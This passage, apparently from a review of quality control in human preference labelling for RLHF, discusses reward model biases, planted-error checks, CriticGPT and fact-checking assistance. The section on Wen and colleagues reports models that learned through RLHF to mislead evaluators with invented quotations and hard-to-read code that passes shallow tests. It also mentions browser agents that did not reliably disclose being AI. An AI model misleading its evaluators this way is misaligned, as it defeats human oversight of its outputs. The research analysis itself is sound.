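| Lists | 89.5% | About as often | 80.7% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 71.9% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 77.3% |
| Flattery | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 74.1% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | 85.7% |

Like people, the reward models preferred lists, but they favored padding, jargon and vague answers much too strongly. Language models acting as judges had a different weakness, choosing the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

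Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%, after removing ties and three-way splits. Three people choosing at random would average 75%. Agreement on length and flattery was slightly below that, so the majority vote is very weak evidence of which answer people preferred in any particular pair. Across many pairs, the votes can still show a general leaning, such as the one against long answers.

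This also weakens one of the main findings, that the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs across the five features and on about 40% of the flattery pairs. If the human votes on flattery are close to random, even a perfect reward model would disagree with about half of them. The evidence on jargon and vagueness is stronger, because people agreed with each other more and the reward models disagreed with them on over half the pairs.

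Vagueness is more a matter of content than of style. The model was instructed to mention many aspects of a topic without detail in one version and to explain one aspect in depth in the other, so people who chose the specific answer were rightly responding to its content.

Ordinary preference data wouldn't have revealed the dislike of jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. But when jargon was the main difference between two answers, people preferred it in only about a fifth of pairs. A likely reason is that answers with jargon are often better in other ways, such as being more precise. A reward model trained only on ordinary pairs can easily learn to reward the jargon itself.

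### Retraining on rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used rewritten answers to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had a language model add it to the rejected answer. They left the preferred answer and its label unchanged, so nobody had to judge the new pair. They created 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, sometimes added ordinary examples, and trained the reward models further.

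Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. It also fell by 3 points for length, and rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, but these three changes could be chance. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

The method assumes that adding the feature never makes the rejected answer better than the preferred one. This is reasonable for unnecessary jargon but doubtful for lists. People like lists, and adding one may make the rejected answer easy enough to read that it becomes the better answer. Before creating such pairs, a project should run the human test and exclude any feature that people want.

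Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted points for length. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when they trained the model without the penalty. A likely explanation is that short answers leave less room for doubts and caveats.

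Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction removed a bias or shifted it, since the shift appears only in answers that the newly trained model writes. RewardBench is a fixed set, so the stable scores after retraining don't rule out such a shift. The retraining may still have worked, because Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty, not rewritten pairs. To check for a shift, a developer has to use the corrected reward model to train a language model, or at least to pick the best of several new answers, and then measure length, confidence, flattery and accuracy in the results. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to show that the bias was gone.

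### Confident wording and factual errors

A confident tone can also make annotators less likely to notice errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, using language models that are now several generations old. They instructed the models to answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowd annotators, who couldn't see the instructions, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

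| Instruction to the model | Crowd annotators found a factual error | The researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd annotators reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The annotators had been told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but that evidently wasn't enough. The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers of each kind, so the difference between their error rates of 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The gap between the annotators' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% for assertive answers is far too large to be chance.

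The experiment changed more than the tone because the models wrote new answers under each instruction. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. A double rewrite of the same answers would have been a cleaner test.

Hosking and colleagues found a related problem when they showed annotators some answers under the wrong prompt. The annotators rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often. The annotators had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt, so the factual label should have stayed the same. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a general impression first and let it influence their other ratings. If so, an annotator who likes an answer's confident tone may also judge its facts too generously.

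A project can test for this with the faulty version of the egg answer. One group of annotators reads "Boiled eggs keep for three weeks", and another reads "I think boiled eggs keep for about three weeks, but I'm not certain." Both groups should judge only whether three weeks is correct. Their overall preferences could reasonably differ, because the second wording gives the user a reason to check. If more annotators accept the three weeks in the confident version, its tone is causing some of them to miss the error.

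## Tests in which the right label is known

Gold labels are labels the project treats as correct because they come from a computer test, an answer key or slow expert review. The project mixes pairs with gold labels into the ordinary work and counts how often each annotator gets them right. This can reveal mistakes that consistency tests can't, such as an annotator's sincere belief that boiled eggs keep for three weeks.

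### Easy and hard checks

Some of these checks are so easy that anyone who is reading will pass, while others defeat experienced professionals.

| Check | Example with the eggs | Who tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed check | The prompt ends with "Choose the left answer" | People who skip the prompt |
| Answer to a different prompt | One answer explains how to clean a fridge | People who don't compare the answers with the question |
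| Ordinary-looking known-answer pair | One answer gives a week, the other only mentions that eggs are nutritious | People who judge carelessly |
| Planted error | The friendly answer gives three weeks, the other gives one | People who don't check facts, or don't know enough to |

An instructed check doesn't require annotators to judge the answers. A careful annotator who reads both answers closely can still fail it by only glancing at the end of a long prompt.

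Hosking and colleagues used answers placed under the wrong prompt as attention checks. In over 97% of these pairs, annotators rated the misplaced answer lower than the other one, which is good evidence that most of them were paying attention. But in the same paper's experiment on confident wording, annotators reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers found. Annotators can notice an answer on the wrong subject in seconds but may need to run a search to catch a wrong date, so passing the attention check was no evidence that they could find factual errors.

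### Known-answer pairs and bonuses

An ordinary-looking pair is a better test of judgement, provided that one answer is clearly better. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, give examples of unsuitable pairs, including one in which both answers are long, competent histories of the bed. Matching the answer key on such a pair is largely luck.

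An annotator's score is easier to interpret on clear-cut pairs. If careful people always label such pairs correctly, the expected score is (1 + c) / 2, where c is the share of pairs the annotator labels with care. *How Humans Help LLMs* uses the same formula for repeated pairs.

Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model to find clear-cut pairs. It predicts the preference for each pair, and they keep the pairs with the most certain predictions. They suggest that experts then review the shortlist. To compare such pairs with instructed checks, they hired 90 annotators through Prolific. Each annotator saw nine pairs of answers to questions such as how to smuggle weapons past customs, and chose the safer answer in each pair.

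Two of the nine pairs were checks. For 45 annotators, these looked like the other seven pairs. The remaining 45 annotators saw the same two checks with an added sentence telling them which answer to select. The task description promised a bonus worth half the base pay, which annotators received only if they got both checks right.

| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, annotators who passed both checks | Accuracy of those who missed at least one |
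|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% |

In both groups, people who passed the checks did better on the rest of the work. The gap was 11 points with realistic checks and 7 with instructed ones, and Liu and colleagues conclude that realistic checks are better at identifying good annotators. That is plausible, but the four-point difference could easily be chance, since its margin of error would be about ten points even if each group had split evenly between passing and failing. The other seven pairs were also fairly easy, because the researchers chose ones where a reward model's confidence was above 90%, so the experiment doesn't show that either check predicts who will catch a subtle error.

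One of the instructed checks was also weaker than it looked. It told annotators to select the second answer to a question about harvesting endangered species, but that was the safer answer, so people who overlooked the instruction would probably have passed anyway. The other check told them to select an answer that explained how to humiliate an ex online, so anyone who missed the instruction and did the actual task properly would have failed.

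Everyone worked for the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether it made people more careful. Liu and colleagues' mathematical model suggests that an annotator who knows the pass mark gains nothing by doing much better than it requires. With more checks, bad luck is less likely to make her fail, so she can reduce her effort until she is only just above the mark. A company that pays this kind of bonus should therefore set the mark at the quality it wants, rather than the lowest it would tolerate. Paying in proportion to the score rewards every improvement but gives the company less control over the minimum standard.

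### How many checks are needed

Two checks can be enough to compare groups of people, but they reveal little about one person, because someone who guesses will pass both a quarter of the time. The table gives the chance of passing for annotators who miss different shares of the checks, assuming all checks are equally hard.

| Share missed | 2 out of 2 right | 5 out of 5 right | 20 out of 20 right | At least 18 out of 20 right |
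|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 12% | 68% |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | Almost never | Almost never |

An annotator who misses 30% of planted errors has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of getting through five checks without a mistake. With 20 checks, the chance falls to about one in 1,250 (0.7²⁰). But requiring a perfect score on 20 checks would also deny the bonus to nearly two-thirds of annotators who miss only 5%. Allowing up to two mistakes would give the bonus to 92% of them and still deny it to 96% of those who miss 30%.

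Twenty checks can separate good annotators from poor ones, but they don't measure anyone's accuracy precisely. If an annotator catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her score of 70% has a margin of error of about 20 points. With 100 checks, the margin is 9 points. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred known-answer pairs. If 2% of pairs were checks, someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week would see 20 checks a week and reach 100 in five weeks.

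### Planting an error

The designer plants an error by changing one detail in a fact-checked answer, then records the change and why the new detail is wrong. As with the twin cases, the error should go into the answer that annotators would otherwise prefer. The other answer should be a different text rather than the unedited original, because two answers that differ by a single word draw attention to that word.

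Annotators can also choose the right answer by luck. If the two answers are otherwise equally attractive, someone who notices 40% of the planted errors and guesses on the rest will choose correctly 70% of the time. To correct for this, the project can double the score and subtract 100 percentage points, which turns 70% back into 40%.

Asking annotators to mark the error would keep them from passing by luck, but might make them more alert than usual. In Hosking and colleagues' study, overall scores tracked errors more closely when people went through a list of possible errors first than when they judged only overall quality. If the usual form doesn't ask about errors, a check that does will probably overstate how many the annotators catch in normal work. Checks that ask about errors should include some correct answers, since otherwise an annotator could get full marks by reporting an error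 every time.

### OpenAI's CriticGPT study

OpenAI used planted errors on a large scale to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that wrote critiques of code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The project began from a worry that even experts would soon be unable to judge models' answers reliably.

Code can look right and still be wrong. One of the paper's examples is a function that should open files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's version checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir", so it would also have opened files in "/safedir2".

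OpenAI obtained code with known faults by paying contractors to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. They also ran an AI critic on the altered code three times and were supposed to keep a bug only if the critic missed it at least once. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder to find.

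The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model on their rankings and used it to train CriticGPT, much as it trained ChatGPT. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but they agreed much more when they had a description of a known bug to check against.

For comparison, other contractors reviewed altered code themselves. They came from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training labels and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. The median review took about 50 minutes. Contractors given a description of each bug then judged whether the reviewer had found it.

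The reviewers caught substantially fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments. The reviewers also sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to spot. They were typical of the people OpenAI employed, and McAleese and colleagues accept that better reviewers surely exist.

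The number of bugs caught somewhat overstates how well the models did, because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the planted bug. The models also reported many more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Still, for code whose bugs occurred naturally, contractors who compared whole critiques preferred CriticGPT's to the human reviewers' 63% of the time.

### Whether the critiques helped people

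OpenAI also tested CriticGPT as an assistant by filling in the review form with CriticGPT's comments before the reviewer began. Reviewers often deleted comments and less often added their own. The assisted reviews covered the serious problems more completely than unaided reviews, and had fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than critiques by CriticGPT alone. Contractors preferred the assisted reviews to unaided ones 60% of the time.

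Critiques from an early critic made no significant difference to how well people chose between two answers, which is the task in preference labelling. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the working one and could not run the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard enough, but only one critique of each solution.

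Models have improved so much since 2024 that these results are a poor guide to what a critic can find today. People may still have trouble using a critic's help. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants left most of the harder mistakes in pre-filled labels unchanged, although their task was not code review.

### Answers first rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found that the critique identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques and gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

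The 24% is a share of the answers that CriticGPT flagged, while the 6% is a share of "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT flagged 250 out of 1,000 answers, reviewing those 250 with critiques would turn up 60 bad ones, as many as reviewing all 1,000 without critiques. The paper doesn't report the share that CriticGPT flagged, so the two figures can't show whether people found more bad answers in total with its help.

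A critic can still help decide which answers to review again. In the example, the project finds 60 bad answers with a quarter of the reviews. McAleese and colleagues got even better results by starting with the critiques their reward model scored highest, which raised the chance of finding a real problem and reduced the share of imaginary problems.

The gap between 24% and 6% may have two causes. CriticGPT may have picked out worse answers, or its critiques may have changed how people judged them, by pointing out real errors or by persuading people of false ones. To separate these effects, a project could show the critiques to a random half of the people reviewing the flagged answers, then have experts judge the answers on which the two groups disagree. Even the 6% rate is a reason not to use one annotator's "flawless" rating as a gold label.

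### How the checks themselves go wrong

Annotators who catch 70% of planted errors may catch a larger or smaller share of natural ones, because planted errors may be easier or harder to catch. OpenAI's planted bugs were harder to catch and more serious than the natural bugs in the study. But an annotator had already found the natural bugs, so they were bound to be fairly easy. Neither set included bugs that nobody had noticed.

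People may also learn to look only for the kinds of error that a project plants. CriticGPT similarly learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. If every planted error is a wrong number, and annotators get feedback on their results, they may start checking numbers and skimming everything else. Designers can avoid this by copying the kinds of mistake that experts have found in the model's real answers. McAleese and colleagues also suggest training models to plant errors that resemble the ones they make naturally.

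Annotators can also learn to recognise the checks. Liu and colleagues warn that a small set of golden questions is open to attack, citing 2018 work by Alessandro Checco and colleagues. The attack described in that work relied on workers pooling what they had seen, which is easier when the same few questions recur. Using a large set and regularly replacing its questions makes this harder.

Annotators can also recognize edited answers, for instance because the style changes in the altered sentence. OpenAI tested for this by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code, and found that small models had difficulty. A smaller project can mix the checks with ordinary pairs and ask a few colleagues to pick them out. If the colleagues do better than chance, annotators probably will too.

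The answer key may also be wrong. Liu and colleagues tested their method of choosing pairs on six preference datasets. On most of them, the reward model matched the existing label for over 90% of the pairs it was most certain about. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the existing labels, but without an expert review, a key based on the model's choices could be wrong on nearly one pair in ten.

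Suppose a set of 20 checks has the wrong answer recorded for two pairs, and the pass mark is 18. An annotator who misjudges 5% of pairs would pass only about 43% of the time, compared with 92% if every recorded answer were correct. She might then lose her bonus or her job because she labeled those two pairs correctly.

The project lead should recheck pairs on which many good annotators contradict the key. Majority vote shouldn't settle them, because planted errors are meant to reveal mistakes that most people make. If 30 of 40 annotators accept a claim that boiled eggs keep for three weeks, the lead should consult a food-safety reference before changing the key.

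### Annotators who hand the task to a chatbot

An annotator can also pass the checks by having a chatbot take them. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, the original report of the cheating story mentioned earlier, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor had used it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which referred to the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, told Cox that it bans the practice and removes anyone it catches.

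How often this happens in preference labelling is unknown. The best recent figures are about written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, run between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed some that came from a chatbot. This doesn't show what share of the answers came from chatbots. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

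Chatbot use is harder to detect in a preference label than in written work. Two-thirds of the 44 researchers had recognised the chatbot's writing style, which a click on "A is better" doesn't reveal. OpenAI's contractors also write critiques, so checkers can look for repeated words, certain punctuation and very quick completion. An internal document that Cox obtained tells checkers to judge the overall pattern and not to use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable. It also tells them not to explain their suspicions, because people would learn what to hide.

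Attention checks are of little use against AI programs. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Westwood in which a fairly simple AI program passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Those checks were survey questions, but a model that can answer them can also follow an instruction to choose the left answer.

Harder known-answer pairs may not reveal chatbot use either, and could even make a chatbot look like the best annotator. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders and 165 US crowd workers on text classification tasks. The models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, while the crowd workers agreed with the coders less often. If preference labelling is similar, dismissing everyone with a low score may remove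 honest people and keep those who copy from a chatbot.

Known-answer pairs still catch other kinds of bad work. A fourth contractor told Cox they had chosen answers at random, or deliberately chosen the worst one, while working for various AI companies. Someone who guesses will get about half of the pairs right, and someone who always picks the worst answer will get almost none.

To catch annotators who copy their labels from a chatbot, a project can test them with pairs that popular chatbots get wrong but attentive people get right. An annotator who repeatedly makes the chatbot's mistakes has probably been copying it. One shared mistake is weak evidence, since the same confident wording could mislead both the annotator and the chatbot. The project also has to replace the pairs often, because each new model will get some of them right.

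It is also worth asking people which AI tools they used. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found such a question surprisingly effective for its low cost. In the same study, three AI agents that can operate a web browser were given surveys to fill in. They sometimes refused on ethical grounds, and they did not consistently identify themselves as AI. One was detectable because it pasted its answers, but blocking copy and paste will not stop someone from showing a chatbot the pair of responses and clicking on its choice.

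*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test that needs no answer key. A chatbot labels the pairs, which are then grouped by its label. Within each group, the test compares how often two annotators' labels match on the same pair with how often one annotator's label on one pair matches the other's label on a different pair. If labels match more often on the same pair, the annotators' answers must contain something that the chatbot's label doesn't capture.

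Suppose the chatbot chose A on 200 pairs, careful annotators choose A on 70% of these, and two careful annotators give the same pair the same label 80% of the time. Their labels for different pairs would match by chance 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A careful annotator's score is the difference, 22 points. An annotator who copies the chatbot always answers A, so she matches a careful colleague 70% of the time whether or not they labelled the same pair. Her score is zero, and so is the score of an annotator who tosses a coin.

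The test requires pairs on which people often disagree with the chatbot. If everyone chooses A whenever the chatbot does, careful people also score zero. It also works best with the same model that the cheats use. Zhang and colleagues tested it on real labels, but with simulated cheats, and found it more reliable than the alternatives when the crowd included several kinds of low-effort annotator. They say it may miss someone who forms her own opinion and then adjusts it after consulting a chatbot. Project staff who suspect this could have some annotators label a batch under supervision and check whether their choices match the chatbot's less often.

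## How often annotators approve wrong answers, and what help reduces it

Known-answer pairs can show that an annotator misses errors, but a developer also needs to know how many wrong answers the annotators approve as a group. Researchers have measured this mostly by asking people whether a single answer is right. That task is simpler than choosing between two answers, but the results still matter for preference labels, because an annotator who believes a wrong answer has no factual reason to reject it and will compare it with the other answer on style.

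### Three ways to count the mistakes

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that annotators approve. The overall error rate is the share of all judged answers that they misjudge, either by approving wrong answers or by rejecting right ones. A developer who trains on approved answers also needs to know what share of those is wrong, which depends on the model as well as the annotators.

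Suppose annotators judge 1,000 answers, of which 400 are wrong, and approve 85% of the 600 right ones.

| | False positive rate of 30% | False positive rate of 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 510 of 600 | 510 of 600 |
| Wrong answers approved | 120 of 400 | 192 of 400 |
| Overall error rate | 21% | 28% |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 120 of 630 (19%) | 192 of 702 (27%) |

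The approval rate rises from 63% to 70%, although the answers are no better. A developer who tracked only the approval rate would think the model had improved.

If w is the share of answers that are wrong, f the false positive rate and a the share of right answers that annotators approve, then

wrong share of approved answers = wf / (wf + (1 − w)a)

If only one answer in ten is wrong, a false positive rate of 48% would leave 6% of the approved answers wrong. The approved data can therefore be clean even when annotators are careless, because the model made few mistakes. The overall error rate can also look reassuring, since an annotator who approves everything would be wrong on only 10% of those answers, despite a false positive rate of 100%.

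### Wrong answers before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. They had people judge the answers that two models, small for the time at about 7 billion parameters each, gave before and after RLHF.

The first model, based on Llama 2, answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY test. It picked one of two answers and argued for its choice. The second, based on Deepseek-Coder, wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS test. Each problem had an average of 34 automatic checks for whether a program was correct.

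For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements to build a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their annotators, who in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

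The 35 annotators for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, but dropped the weakest after a training round, including some who blindly agreed with the model. The remaining annotators were probably more careful than average.

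| Task and reward | Change in approval | Overall error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Annotators approved more of the answers after RLHF, but the models were barely more accurate. The two reading rows start from the same model, but their false positive rates before training differ because the researchers counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and that set of questions differed between the two reward models.

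An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two options looks worse than chance, partly because Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection. An annotator who was unsure about a right answer was therefore marked wrong. This cannot have inflated the false positive rates, because an annotator who was unsure about a wrong answer was counted as correctly rejecting it.

Each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions. If one person judged each answer, the margin of error on an increase would be about 13 points, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be chance. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the annotators in the two reading experiments and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible annotators do not explain the increases. Annotators also tried at least as hard when judging answers from the model after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions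 both before and after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

### How the answers misled people

Before RLHF, the reading model's wrong answers were often easy to spot. It might start by arguing for answer A and end by arguing for B, or offer an irrelevant quotation. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more relevant. In one case, it wrongly claimed that open-access journals would bring publishers more money, and supported this with made-up quotations about billions of dollars in economic benefits. The annotator accepted the answer, citing those statistics.

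Training changed the programs in ways that made the student annotators' usual checks less effective. Students tended to look first for common faults, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. It also used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students found its programs harder to read and relied more on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed all three to five of those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them but failed the first test the annotator wrote.

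Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward given only for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### What the models could read

The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each passage to about 482 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

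Trying to answer correctly would have earned the model little extra reward. Even before RLHF, it chose answer B 88.5% of the time. After Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, they no longer saw the reward rise as accuracy fell, so that original pattern may also depend on the older model or its prompt.

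According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the limited information as deliberate, since real annotators cannot check long texts either. That is a fair reason to study a poorly informed judge, but it does little to justify hiding most of the passage from the model, because a developer training a model to answer questions about a text would normally let it read the text.

The annotators had the passages and the gold labels were sound, so the measurements of human error are still valid. Under time pressure, annotators approved 41% to 47% of the model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65% to 70% afterwards. But the reading experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF would cause such a rise.

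Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know how convincing their remaining wrong answers were. They might be just as misleading, but there would be fewer. Suppose annotators approve 70% of wrong answers and 85% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 45% of the approved answers are wrong. If 28% of all answers are wrong, as in the repeated experiment, 24% of the approved answers are wrong.

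The programming result has held up better because the reward came from running the programs. However, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment. The rise from 30% to 48% is still a reasonable warning about what can happen when a model trains against checks as shallow as the annotators' own, though results from a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 are weak evidence of the size of the effect today.

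### Giving people the cases an AI is unsure about

If annotators miss many errors, an AI can check the answers and pass only the doubtful ones to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, had given to users. Three people trained in fact-checking had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the gold label.

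The AI checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

| Who judged the sentences | Share judged correctly |
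|---|---|
| Single annotators | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of annotators | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with annotators voting on its unsure cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with annotators shown search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The annotators were 475 crowdworkers from Prolific who were not selected for fact-checking skill. The study's appendix gives 84.7% for their majority vote, not 80.6%, but both figures are below the AI's.

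People could still improve on the AI because it was wrong more often when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the annotators' vote was right 71.3% of the time. These sentences made up about 15% of the total, so the 11-point improvement on them raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new sentences.

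The study reports accuracy but not false positives, so it doesn't show how many more false sentences people rejected. A project that copies the method should count approved false sentences and rejected true ones separately, because one mistake may matter much more than the other.

### Why showing the verdict backfired

Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of help on the unsure cases, each with a separate group of annotators, and compared these groups with one that had no help. The figures below are for single annotators.

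| What annotators saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in that row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%, since the study doesn't report it. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better than those who saw only the quotations when the AI was right, but much worse than people who had no help when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, in which annotators accept AI mistakes they would have avoided on their own.

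The AI was wrong on two in five of these sentences, so the harm cancelled most of the benefit. Most forms of help that included the AI's reasoning or verdict brought no significant improvement overall. Search results with quotations did bring a significant improvement, because they helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

This is probably because a verdict with reasons lets an annotator skip the judgement, while quotations save her the search but still leave her to judge the answer. Suppose an answer claims that boiled eggs keep for three weeks, and the AI checker finds a food-safety page that gives one week but misreads it. An annotator who sees only the quotation from that page will probably notice the conflict. If she sees "Accurate: official sources confirm this" above the quotation, she may not read it.

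Annotators over-relied on the tool despite warnings in several places that its information could be misleading and its verdict incorrect. Showing them one argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate" avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help them even when the AI was right. That version had about twice as much text as any other, and annotators may have ignored it.

Letting people discover the AI's mistakes may not be enough either. In *Bias in the Loop*, the AI's accuracy on the first three screens of pre-filled labels made no difference to how people handled the next seven. People with less favourable views of AI corrected more of its errors. People also showed a weak tendency to leave errors alone when correcting them took extra work, so the form should make rejecting a suggestion as easy as accepting it.

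### Why the help stopped working

The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% wasn't entirely due to the quotations. The 89.3% came from the first round of the study, when the annotators were new to the task, and the 91.3% came from a later round that was open to people who had already taken part.

In a final round, annotators without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. Combining annotators' votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy when annotators had no help and 90.5% when they had search results and quotations. Most of the improvement came from practice alone, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference.

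Once annotators had practice, help that included the AI's verdict made them less accurate on the unsure cases. They were right 74.1% of the time on their own, but only 70.0% when they saw the AI's full output with its confidence. The AI was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences. As annotators improved, they had less to gain from its correct verdicts and more to lose by following the wrong ones.

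Some of the apparent learning could be selection, because the people who kept coming back may have been better from the start. Either way, help that works for new annotators may not suit the people who are still on the project six months later. A project can check whether the help still works by hiding it on a random tenth of the known-answer items and comparing accuracy with and without it every few weeks.

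### When people have less to add

The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people, not selected for expertise, on 1,886 questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. On the 952 questions used for the main comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two answers by confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, a gain over the AI alone that was far too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

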